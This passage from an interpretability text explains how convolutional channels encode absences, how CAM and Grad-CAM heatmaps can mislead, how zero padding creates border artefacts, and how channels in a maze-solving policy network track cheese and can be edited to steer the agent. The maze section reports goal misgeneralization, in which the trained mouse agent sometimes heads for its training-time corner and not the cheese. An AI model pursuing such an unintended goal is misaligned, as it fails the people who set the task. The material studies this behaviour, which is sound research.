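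The patch that most strongly activates the first output shows rightward motion, and so does a map of the pixels that contributed to the response. A reader would call the output a detector of rightward motion and then be puzzled when it gave 0 for a scene with plenty of rightward motion.

Since the weights are hand-made, this shows only that a network can work this way. The second experiment used a trained network. Hesse and colleagues generated 20,000 small black pictures with 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels. Half of the pictures also had one green pixel, and a tiny network learned to tell the two halves apart. One of its hidden channels responded to red and blue, and the other to green. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from the red and blue channel and a negative weight from the green one. This output averaged 0.22 on pictures without green, and the average fell to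 −0.11 when the researchers added a green pixel.

The kernels in this network are 1×1, so each cell of a map depends on a single pixel. Before the final averaging, the map for "no green pixel" is bright at the red and blue pixels, and these cells stay equally bright when a green pixel appears elsewhere. Because the bright cells appear in pictures both with and without a green pixel, they can't explain why the network gave one answer rather than the other. The network also has no biases, so it outputs 0 for both answers on an entirely black picture, even though that picture has no green pixel.

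The other output, for pictures with green, has a negative weight from red and blue. By the definition it encodes the absence of red and blue pixels, even though these are equally common in both classes. A channel can thus encode an absence that is no use for the task. (Training did not always succeed with such a small network, so these results come from the best of five runs.)

### Pasting patches into photographs

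Hesse and colleagues tested whether ordinary image classifiers do this, using networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last layer before classification, they took the 100 photographs with the highest average response. They pasted a 48×48-pixel patch into a random corner of each photograph and measured the average again. They found the least activating patches for each channel by searching other photographs, and used random patches as a control because any patch hides part of the picture and adds edges.

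| Patch in the corner | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Such a patch covers less than 5% of a 224×224 picture, the usual size for these networks. Yet the least activating patch removed about two thirds of the response in VGG19 and five sixths in ResNet-50. These pictures are also deliberately constructed tense images, because the photograph excites the channel while the patch inhibits it.

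The patches can also be used to test the NOT in Mu and Andreas's formulas, because a concept that suppresses a channel should lower its response more than a random patch does. Hesse and colleagues repeated the random control on the channels whose formulas contain a NOT. In VGG19, the average response was 2.53 with random patches and 2.51 with patches of the negated concept. In ResNet-50, it was 0.15 with both. A NOT in one of these formulas is therefore not evidence that the concept suppresses the channel.

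The effect of the least activating patches varies with depth. In ResNet-50, it was strong in the first and last groups of layers but much weaker in the two groups between them, where the averages fell only from 0.45 to 0.38 and from 0.24 to 0.18 relative to random patches. The effect also grew with patch size, and VGG19's average fell to −0.38 with 64×64 patches.

That negative number shows that the averages come from values before ReLU, which makes them harder to interpret. A few strongly negative cells near the patch could pull the average down while the cells over the original object stay as bright as before. In VGG19, ReLU would then turn the negative cells into zeros, and the layers above would receive a much smaller change than the table suggests.

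Hesse and colleagues also found that the least activating patches gave significantly different responses from random patches in all 512 channels of VGG19 and in 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50. They conclude that most channels encode absences. That follows from their definition, but the count is weak evidence of how much the absences matter, because the search picked each channel's patches for their low responses.

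A more useful test is whether the network's answers change. For each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the channel that mattered most to the answer and pasted the eight patches that activated it least along the photograph's border. The answer changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But the patches often show other animals, and eight pieces of another animal could themselves lead the network to name that animal. So they ran a stricter version in which no channel could rise above its original activation. The patches then changed 8.2% of answers, compared with 3.5% for random ones. Suppression alone does change some answers, but far fewer than the 84% in the first test. Since the patches targeted only one channel per photograph, suppressing several at once could have a larger effect.

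### Telling similar breeds apart

Hesse and colleagues looked at channels in ResNet-50 that were important for a particular class, and found that a channel that responded to one species or breed was often inhibited by related ones. For instance, one channel responded to Border Collies and was inhibited by Leonbergers, another breed of dog. This makes sense because a snout or a furry ear fits many breeds, so ruling out the others helps the network choose among them. A Border Collie's channel may therefore be bright partly because nothing in the picture looks like a Leonberger.

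They printed three such channels and, for each, hand-picked three of the eight least activating patches. The full sets of eight show several unrelated concepts, so unrelated concepts can suppress the same channel, just as they can excite a polysemantic one.

Hamblin and colleagues had found less order when they compared the photographs that most excite and most inhibit randomly chosen features in InceptionV1. In the first layer, the two sets were roughly colour-reversed versions of each other, such as orange above black and black above orange. In late layers, the pairs seemed arbitrary. People could learn to predict the inhibiting pictures from the exciting ones in the first layer, but not in later ones. The two findings may be compatible, since only Hesse and colleagues selected channels that mattered for one class. Nobody has yet counted how many channels are inhibited mainly by things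 closely related to what excites them.

### A skin-lesion classifier that relied on a missing patch

A network that relies on something being missing can make errors that are hard to spot. In a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, many benign cases have a coloured patch next to the lesion, and a classifier can learn to look for the patch. Hesse and colleagues made an extreme version in which every benign training picture had an artificial patch and no malignant one did. They trained a variant of ResNet-50 on 1,168 of these pictures.

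A known remedy is to penalize the network during training whenever pixels in the patch affect its output for the correct class. Only benign pictures have patches, so this penalty covers only the "benign" output. The "malignant" output can still drop when a picture contains a patch, so Hesse and colleagues added a second penalty for that output. The table gives the share of pictures that each version classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

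| Training | Benign, with patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Penalty on the benign output | 96% | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Penalty on both outputs | 91% | 74% | 88% | 43% |

Without a penalty, the network classified a lesion as malignant if there was no patch. With the first penalty, the problem seemed largely fixed on pictures without patches, but a patch still reduced the network's accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 17%. A map of the pixels behind a "malignant" answer would not have revealed this reliance on a missing patch, because the picture had no patch to highlight.

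With both penalties, average accuracy on pictures without patches was 81%, the same as for a network trained without any patches. Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that they had removed the bias, but the last column shows that a patch still cut accuracy on malignant lesions by more than half, to below the 50% expected from guessing. They also chose the strength of the penalty by testing on unbiased pictures, which someone with only a biased collection wouldn't have.

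The second penalty also helped when only half of the training pictures followed the pattern. Average accuracy on pictures with the pattern reversed was 41% with no penalty, 46% with one and 64% with both.

### Two ways to find what is missing

The second penalty comes from one of the two methods that Hesse and colleagues propose for finding encoded absences. Attribution methods score each pixel by how much it raised or lowered an output, and people usually apply them to pictures of the output's own class. In the example a − 2b, such a picture has b = 0, so b contributes −2·0 = 0 and the map can't show its effect. On a picture with b = 1, the contribution is −2. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute scores for a class on pictures of *other* classes and look for negative regions. In a benign picture with a patch, the patch scored strongly negative for the "malignant" output.

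With 1,000 classes, this requires many maps. Fewer are needed if we look only at the photographs that contain a channel's least activating patches. In ResNet-50, the negative scores on these photographs averaged 178, compared with 112 on random ones. Even the random photographs scored high, partly because attribution is noisy, so a negative region on its own is weak evidence.

The other method is to find the input with the lowest pre-activation, either by searching photographs or by adjusting the pixels of an artificial image. It has to use values from before ReLU because the bare wall, the duck and the pigeon all give 0 afterward. The gradient is also zero there, so an optimizer can't use it to adjust the pixels.

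Hamblin and colleagues object to drawing strong conclusions from such minimal images. ReLU discards negative values, so lowering a response from −2 to −50 has no effect on the rest of the network. They argue that negative weights matter when something else excites the channel, and that researchers should therefore study the tense images. The patch experiment partly answers this objection, because the minimal patches also lowered the response in photographs that excited the channel.

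Hesse and colleagues acknowledge, among other limits, that nobody can add a concept exactly as their definition requires, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Pasting in a snout covers whatever was there, and removing one means filling the hole with something. In the green-pixel network, where they could add the pixel just as the data generator would, the average fell to −0.11 both this way and with a pasted patch. For the skin lesions, the first method lowered the "malignant" output from −0.06 to −0.73 and the pasted patch lowered it to −0.98, so the patch overstated the effect somewhat.

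They also assume that a concept corresponds to a single channel. If the network spreads it over several, the same definition applies to a weighted mixture of channels, but someone first has to find the right weights.

How to read a channel's sign also depends on the activation function. With ReLU, only positive values reach the next layer. With tanh or leaky ReLU, negative values get through as well, so a channel could be −3 when a face is present and +3 when it is absent. The image that minimizes this channel would then show what it detects. To know which sign to treat as a detection, one would have to look at how later layers use the values.

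### Two-tailed responses in the visual brain

A low response in a brain cell can carry more information than a zero after ReLU. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, studied V4, the area of the monkey brain that Pospisil and colleagues compared with AlexNet. They found that the responses of many cells had two tails, with some photographs raising a cell's firing well above its usual rate and others lowering it well below. They had expected most photographs to leave a cell almost silent and a few to excite it strongly.

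They measured this with skewness, which is near 0 for a symmetric distribution and about 2 for one with a single long tail of strong responses. The median was 0.87 for 219 cells in V4, compared with 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet-50 and 4.43 in a late layer. The comparison is biased towards finding less skew in the brain, because they measured the units after ReLU, which cuts off any lower tail. A bell curve would also score 0, so low skewness alone doesn't show that something specific inhibits a cell.

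The recordings provide better evidence. Gondur and colleagues trained a model of each cell and used it to pick, from 500,000 photographs, the ten that should excite the cell most and the ten that should excite it least. They showed these to the monkey in a later session. The typical response to the predicted best pictures was higher than 98.5% of responses to random photographs, and the typical response to the predicted worst was higher than only 5.5%. The worst pictures also reduced firing below its level on a blank grey screen, which suggests that they suppressed the cells.

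In a task like the one Borowski and colleagues used, participants chose which of two photographs would excite a modelled V4 cell more. They did best after seeing both the most and the least activating pictures. For units in ResNet-50, however, adding the least activating pictures to the most activating ones made no difference, which agrees with the trouble people had with late layers of InceptionV1. A person may therefore learn little about what a deep channel does from its minimal images, even when those images suppress it.

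Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, found the same kind of cell in V1 and V4 of other monkeys and in mice. Many cells had one feature that excited them and another that suppressed them, and their responses changed gradually between the two. Others were closer to classic detectors, which are silent for nearly everything, with a continuous range between the two types. A cell's place in this range was correlated with how much it fires when the monkey is looking at a grey screen. This baseline is like the positive input in ReLU(3 − 2b) because it leaves room for a decrease. A cell that barely fires at rest can hardly fire less, so we can't tell from its silence whether a feature suppresses it or is irrelevant to it.

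## Does a bright spot mark where the feature is? Class activation maps and border effects

An activation map keeps the layout of the image, so a bright cell at the top left suggests that the channel's feature is at the top left of the image. Many people rely on this when they read the heatmaps that researchers lay over X-rays or photographs to explain a classifier's answer. These heatmaps are often class activation maps, which are sums of many channels' maps.

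### One set of activations, a different picture for each class

The team that had found object detectors in scene networks introduced the method a year later. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, call it class activation mapping, or CAM. It needs a network that, like the cat-and-dog network in the first section, classifies a picture from the averages of its last convolutional layer's maps. If f_k is the map of channel k, Z is the number of cells in it and w_k^c is the weight from channel k to class c, the score for class c is

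$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y),\qquad M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c\,f_k(x,y)$$

M_c is the class activation map. Its weights are the same for every picture, while the maps f_k are computed from this one. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero, so the cells of M_c average to the class score, and each cell shows exactly how much its position added to or subtracted from that score.

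Suppose the last layer has two channels, with maps

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

If the class "cat" has weights 0.5 and −1 and the class "dog" has weights 0.1 and 1, the class activation maps are

$$M_{\text{cat}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-3\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_{\text{dog}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The scores are −0.25 for "cat" and 0.85 for "dog". The activations are the same for both classes, but the bottom right cell is the strongest evidence for a dog and the only evidence against a cat. Channel A has the brightest cell, but it adds almost nothing to the "dog" score. Zhou and colleagues show how the map depends on the class with a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

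They describe f_k as a map of where a visual pattern is present. Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt this, since a channel can respond to several patterns or to the absence of one. But CAM's arithmetic doesn't depend on that description, so the 3 in the dog map is correct whatever activated channel B.

### Grad-CAM

CAM requires the averaging step to come right before the class scores, and many networks have more layers in between. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the fixed weights with gradients. For each channel, they compute how much the class score y^c would change with a small change in each cell of the map, and average this over all cells:

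$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In a network where CAM can be used, the gradient is the same in every cell of a map, so Grad-CAM's weights equal CAM's up to a constant factor. In other networks, Grad-CAM's weights depend on the image.

The final ReLU keeps only the evidence in favour of the class. In the example, the cat map becomes 2 at the top left and 0 everywhere else. Once scaled to its own maximum, it looks like a map from an image with a high "cat" score, although the score was negative.

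Selvaraju and colleagues report an extreme case of this. They altered a photograph of a cat and a dog imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the two animals about 10⁻¹⁶ or less. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still marked the cat and the dog. They present this as robustness, which is fair if the aim is to locate the animals. But it also means a map can highlight a cat clearly when the network gives "cat" almost no probability, so the highlight alone doesn't explain the network's answer. To show the evidence against a class, they suggest reversing the sign of the gradients. In the numerical example, this gives a "cat" map with 3 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere.

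The maps can still expose a real fault. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and its maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced set of pictures rose from 82% to 90%, which supports the interpretation that the original network had relied on gender.

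### From drawing boxes to testing the highlighting

Researchers first judged these maps by how well they located objects. Zhou and colleagues kept the cells with values above 20% of a map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. They then compared it with a box drawn by a person. These are the error rates on ImageNet's test photographs, with five guesses allowed.

| Network | Trained with boxes? | Localization error |
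|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet adapted for CAM | No | 42.9% |
| The same, with hand-tuned rules for choosing boxes | No | 37.1% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 34.2% |
| GoogLeNet | Yes | 26.7% |

Coming within three points of AlexNet was impressive for a network that had never been given a box. But these figures are now old, and they don't measure what most users want to know, which is whether the highlighted pixels led to the answer. A box test only checks whether the highlight falls on the object. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, imagine a set of X-rays in which every picture with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network could learn to look for the cross, and a map that correctly marked it would fail the box test. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) reports high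 accuracy together with Grad-CAM maps that overlap poorly with the tumours doctors had marked, but adds that this doesn't establish that the network used anything outside the tumour.

Current evaluations therefore usually change the picture and rerun the network. Selvaraju and colleagues did an early version on 2,510 pictures, comparing their Grad-CAM maps with the effect of covering parts of each picture (occlusion). The rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so both methods agreed with it only loosely.

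One popular score, Average Drop, multiplies the picture by the map, so that only the highlighted parts remain, and measures how far the class probability falls. This score is easy to cheat, because a map that is white all over hides nothing and gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues also tried a map with 0.5 in every pixel except two. It did about as well as maps from real methods, even on a combined score meant to detect such maps.

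To find out which scores are reliable, they drew coloured shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds gave no clue to the class, so a good map should mark only the shape. Of the scores they compared, Average Drop agreed least with the known answers. Scores did better when they were based on removing the most and the least important pixels in turn and blending the gaps into their surroundings. Average Drop is still in use, for example in *Fusion-CAM* (2026). *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, notes that papers on gradient-based methods don't all use the same benchmark. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, the ranking of methods depended on what replaced the removed pixels, although Grad-CAM was among the strongest.

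A random control makes such scores easier to interpret. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a paper on a plant disease classifier, reveals a picture bit by bit in the order the map gives and records how quickly the network's confidence returns. Grad-CAM and a variant scored 0.932 and 0.925, but revealing the pixels in random order scored 0.902. Without that comparison, a reader would greatly overestimate how much the maps contributed.

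### How much of the picture lies behind one cell

In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer produces 14×14 maps, so each cell covers 16×16 pixels when the map is stretched over a 224×224 picture. But the cell's receptive field is 196×196 pixels, so pixels far outside that square could have affected its value.

Those pixels don't all affect the unit equally. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) points out that a pixel in the middle of the receptive field can reach the unit by many more paths than a pixel in the corner. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives the example of three 3×3 convolutions in a row, which produce a 7×7 receptive field. Along one dimension, the numbers of paths from the seven positions are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In two dimensions these multiply, so the central pixel has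 7·7 = 49 paths and each corner has one. The nine pixels in the middle have 361 of the 729 paths, about half.

With more layers, the pattern approaches a bell curve. If all the weights are equal, its standard deviation for n layers with kernels of width k is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n\,(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

| Layers of 3×3 kernels | Width of the receptive field | Standard deviation of the influence |
|---|---|---|
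| 3 | 7 pixels | 1.4 pixels |
| 12 | 25 pixels | 2.8 pixels |
| 48 | 97 pixels | 5.7 pixels |

Increasing the number of layers from 12 to 48 makes the receptive field almost four times as wide but only doubles the width of its influential part, which Luo and colleagues call the effective receptive field. In simulated networks, the effective field grew roughly as the formula predicts. Downsampling widens it, and shortcuts between layers narrow it. The theory covers equal or random weights rather than trained ones, and Luo and colleagues found that the effective field can grow during training.

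The pixels near the centre of the receptive field are therefore usually the best guess for what produced a response, but this is only true on average. In a particular photograph, each pixel's influence also depends on which ReLUs are active, and something near the edge of the field may have produced most of the response. The centre may also lie some way from where the overlay puts the cell, as in the cat-and-dog network. Covering the pixels and rerunning the network is a more direct test.

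### Highlighting in a strip the network cannot use

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that cannot use the bottom 24% of a picture, so the features it uses are certain to lie elsewhere. They took a VGG-16 without its final pooling layer and cut the connections from the bottom nine rows of its 14×14 maps to later layers. The receptive fields of the remaining five rows end 54 pixels above the bottom of the picture, so nothing below that point can affect the output. The correct class was still among the network's top five predictions for 87.0% of ImageNet's validation photographs, compared with 90.4% for an uncut version.

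Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made 100 composite photographs with one animal in the upper part and another of the same class in the unused strip, and generated 100 more with an image model. They scored each heatmap Λ by how much of it fell in the strip:

$$\mu(\Lambda)=\frac{\lVert\Lambda_{\text{strip}}\rVert_2}{\lVert\Lambda\rVert_2}$$

The table gives this ratio multiplied by 100. Apart from HiResCAM, the methods differ in how they calculate each channel's weight.

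| Method | Composite photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The ratio is calculated from the squares of the pixel values, not from the highlighted area, so a heatmap with a score of 22.7 has about 5% of its squared brightness in the strip. A uniformly bright heatmap would score 49. Grad-CAM therefore put much less brightness in the strip than a uniform heatmap would, but it should have put none there.

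Grad-CAM's error comes from using one weight for a whole map. Suppose a channel's activations are 4 and 0 in the top row and 2 and 3 in the bottom row, and the later layers use only the top row. If the gradients are 1 in both top cells and 0 in both bottom cells, their average is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by 0.5, which gives 2 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 1.5 in the bottom row, so two of the three bright cells have no effect on the output. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which leaves 4 and 0 in the top row and zeros in the bottom row.

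When a network averages its maps just before the class scores, every cell in a map has the same gradient, so the two methods agree at the last layer. The finding therefore matters mainly for networks like VGG-16 and for Grad-CAM maps from earlier layers.

A region that HiResCAM leaves dark may still have influenced the answer. Its heatmaps for the cut network were blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, although only the bottom 24% could not affect the answer. The rest of the blank area could, because the large receptive fields of the top five rows extend into it, but the overlay draws those cells higher up.

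### Weighted maps for concepts

The same sum can locate a concept, such as a yellow beak, instead of a class. The right weights are hard to find when the network spreads the concept over several channels. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. It lists attributes that distinguish a class and uses a separate segmentation model to find them in photographs. It then compares the classifier's average activations on regions that show the attribute with those on regions that show other attributes. Each channel's weight is the difference for that channel, averaged over positions.

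If channel A from the earlier example averages 3 on whiskers and 1 on other things, and channel B averages 1 and 2, their weights are 2 and −1. The weighted sum of the two maps is 8 at the top left and −3 at the bottom right. ReLU sets the −3 to 0. ConEx then divides by the response to a typical example of the concept, here 2·3 − 1·1 = 5, and caps the result at 1, so the top left cell gets 1. If A had been 1 there instead of 4, the cell would have been 2/5 = 0.4 and looked faint, whereas scaling to the map's own maximum would have made it fully bright.

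This first map shows where the concept is, but not whether the classifier used it. ConEx therefore multiplies it by a second map, which estimates how much each position contributed to the class score. It also weights each concept by how far the class probability falls when the concept's region is blanked out. Elisha and colleagues report that the resulting heatmaps beat earlier methods on several tests. So far, the method can produce these heatmaps only for convolutional networks.

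Weights learned from examples may not distinguish the feature from things missing from those examples. If channel A also responds to wire fences, and the comparison regions included no fences, a fence could appear in the whisker map. The map also keeps one weight per channel and the same coarse cells with large receptive fields.

### Lines and blind spots from padding

All of these methods start from the channels' own maps, which can have bright areas that don't correspond to anything in the picture. The usual cause is zero padding.

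The edge detector from the first section, with −1 0 1 in every row, gives 0 everywhere on a white wall. But suppose the layer first surrounds a 5×5 white picture with zeros. At the left border, the kernel covers 0 1 1 in each row, for a total of 3 (or 2 in the corners, where one of the kernel's rows lies in the padding). At the right border the total is −3 or −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The map therefore has a bright line down its left side, as if the wall had an edge there.

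In *Mind the Pad* (2020), Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues traced a fault in a traffic-light detector to this effect. The detector found a small, clearly visible light in one video frame but missed it in the next, after the car had moved slightly. When the researchers averaged the maps from the detector's 11th convolutional layer over many road scenes, they saw straight lines that didn't match anything in the scenes.

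The lines raised the score for "background" in a band near the top of the picture. A clearly visible traffic light in this band got a detection score of only 7%, and moving the picture up or down made the light detectable again. Alsallakh and colleagues also placed a single traffic light at one position after another, and the detector missed it exactly when it lay in the band.

Padding can also be uneven. A row of 224 pixels with a zero added at each end has 226 values. A kernel that is three values wide and moves two at a time starts at values 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 223, where it covers values 223 to 225 and misses the zero on the right. The same happens from top to bottom, so during training the kernels cover zeros mostly on the left and at the top, and some of them become lopsided. With 225 pixels, the last position covers the final zero as well. ResNet and MobileNet classifiers reduce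 the size five times in this way, so they need images with a width and height of 32a + 1 pixels for even padding, where a is a whole number, but the standard size for ImageNet is 224×224.

Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five of these classifiers at 225×225, without adding any information to the pictures. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. ResNet-50, for example, went from 75.65% to 76.01%. In the traffic-light detector, they replaced the zero padding with a mirror image of the values at the border. The detector could then find lights in its old blind spot, and retraining it with mirrored padding improved its average precision, a summary of how accurately it finds the lights. The first column gives the minimum intersection over union for a box to count as correct.

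| Required overlap | Padding with zeros | Mirrored padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80.24% | 83.20% |
| 0.50 | 49.58% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 3.7% | 8.44% |

The relative gains are larger on the stricter tests, perhaps because the lines had also distorted the boxes' positions. Padding with zeros remains common partly because it is fast. According to Alsallakh and colleagues, it can make training and use up to 50% faster than the alternatives.

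Some channels seem to specialize in detecting the image border. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) estimates that they make up at least 1.5% to 3% of the filters in deep convolutional networks, and finds that classifiers mostly use them as evidence against narrow classes, such as particular animals. A bright line along the side of such a channel's map means the channel has correctly detected the edge of the picture.

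### Checking a map with a blank picture

Anyone with the network can test for these effects by running a blank picture through it. Alsallakh and colleagues used one in which every input value was zero. Without padding, every patch of a blank picture is the same, so each map has one value throughout. With padding, any lines or bands in the map come from the border. If a photograph's map has a bright line in the same place, the line is probably not a response to the photograph.

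If a map is evenly bright on the blank picture, its channel has a positive resting level, like the edge detector with a bias of +3. A photograph's map is then easier to read as a rise or fall from that level. Subtracting the blank map isn't a safe way to correct a photograph's map, because the padding and the photograph pass through the same ReLUs and their effects don't simply add.

The check can also miss border effects. With mirrored padding, a blank picture always gives even maps, so Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the maps of 30 random pictures instead. If padding lowers a channel's pre-activations along one side, ReLU may turn the whole blank map into zeros and hide the difference. It helps to look at the values before ReLU, or to move one object across the picture, as Alsallakh and colleagues did with the traffic light, and watch for places where the response disappears.

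## Maze and Sokoban networks: maps that show a goal and a plan

Moving one object across a picture can show what a map follows, as well as where it fails. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) moved a piece of cheese around a maze and found channels whose bright spots moved with it. Their network controls a mouse in a simple video game rather than classifying pictures. For each picture of the maze, it gives the probabilities of five moves: up, down, left, right and staying put. Such a network is called a policy network, and its moves make a reading of a map easy to test. If the map marks where the mouse is going, changing the map should send the mouse somewhere else.

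### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the cheese, which during training was always in the top right 5×5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes fetches it and sometimes heads for the top right corner, and in a few mazes it does neither. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the network still navigates competently, but not always to the intended goal.

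Mini and colleagues ran the network in about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divide. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Its choice depends partly on distance. A statistical model predicted 82.4% of outcomes correctly using only the distance between the cheese and the corner and two measures of the distance between the decision square and the cheese. Knowing the cheese's location, even from a perfect map, is therefore not enough to determine where the mouse will go.

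### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The maps come from a layer about halfway through the network. This layer has 128 channels of 16×16 cells, or 32,768 activations per picture. Its values can be negative because they come after a shortcut adds the input of a block of layers to its output, but before the next ReLU.

The team's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), describes how they found the channels. They had built a maze editor and a viewer that redrew the maps after every change. Peli Grietzer looked through the channels and noticed that channel 55 was positive at the cheese and negative elsewhere. When he set it to zero, the mouse became slightly but reliably less likely to go to the cheese, with no other visible change in its behaviour. After looking through the rest, the team found eleven channels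 that followed the cheese when they moved it.

They picked these channels by eye, without a score like the one in Network Dissection. But they could move the cheese without moving any walls, so nothing else in the picture could explain why the spot moved.

### Swapping in activations from another maze

A map that follows the cheese could also carry other information, such as the layout of nearby walls. To test for this, Mini and colleagues ran the network on a second maze and stored its eleven cheese maps. Then they ran it on the first maze, replaced the eleven maps with the stored ones, and ran the remaining layers. If the maps carry only the cheese's position, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differ. If the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse should act in the first maze as though the cheese were at that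 position.

In 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable move at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. A rate near 100% was unlikely in the first case, because a decision square has only a few exits and the same exit often leads toward both cheese positions. The 11% means that the channels also carry information other than the cheese's position.

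In a second measurement, the team averaged the change in move probabilities over all squares in 30 mazes. For comparison, they also swapped eleven other channels, picked at random.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a clearly larger effect when the cheese position differed. But their effect was still about 70% as large when the position was the same (0.88 against 1.26), so on this measure most of the disturbance came from other differences between the mazes. In the blog post, Turner calls the result a bit weaker than he would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese. The team may have picked channels that strongly affect the moves in any case. The average also counts a change at an unimportant square as much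 as one at the decision square, so the 40% and 11% figures are probably more useful.

### Steering the mouse with one activation

The team also edited the maps. They set a single cell of channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations alone. They had chosen 5.5 by trying different strengths on one maze. The mouse often went towards the part of the maze under that cell and ignored the real cheese. Each cell covers about one and a half squares of the 25×25 grid in each direction, so the target is approximate.

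To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues took the shortest route from the start to the target square and computed

$$P=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

where n is the number of moves on the route and π(a_i | s_i) is the probability that the mouse makes the i-th move when it is on the right square. For three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.43. They removed the cheese and tried every square as a target. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they set one cell in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

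These scores are not success rates. If a route of ten moves has a score of 0.647, the mouse follows it without a wrong step only 0.647¹⁰ of the time, or about 1.3%. With a score of 0.695, this rises to 2.6%. The mouse reaches the target more often than that because it can wander and still arrive, but how much more often can't be calculated from the score.

The edit worked best near the route from the bottom left, where the mouse starts, to the top right. With seven of the channels edited, the average score fell from about 0.9 for squares on this route to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from it. The score also fell as mazes got bigger. In a comment under the blog post, a team member guessed, without measuring it, that an edit of about eleven activations would succeed half the time for the top left of the largest mazes and 14% of the time for the bottom right. Even far from the usual route,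 the edit raised the score above that of the unedited network.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also get information about the cheese from outside these eleven channels.

### Where the cheese is, or where to go

The blog post presents channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. One commenter asked why it wasn't the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. The steering experiments can't distinguish between the two, since changing either would send the mouse to a different square.

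The team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for a part of the computation that draws the mouse to a place, and that this place depends on where the cheese is, if there is any. A record of the cheese's position is then one component of the motivation, and every motivation has to consist of components that aren't motivations themselves. The team also replied that several channels hold the position, and each seems to start a computation that leads the mouse to the cheese under slightly different conditions. For instance, editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 worked only in certain parts of the maze.

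The commenter agreed that motivations reduce to simple operations, but thought the distinction still has practical consequences. This mouse goes wherever the edited map shows the cheese. An agent that makes complicated plans would respond to a changed belief in ways that are hard to predict, so giving it a different task would require finding and editing its values. The team member who replied agreed.

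The team's definition of "motivation" includes the belief, so that side of the dispute is about what the word means. Whether the spot gets stronger when the mouse is about to fetch the cheese is a separate question. Three results suggest that the map mostly records a position.

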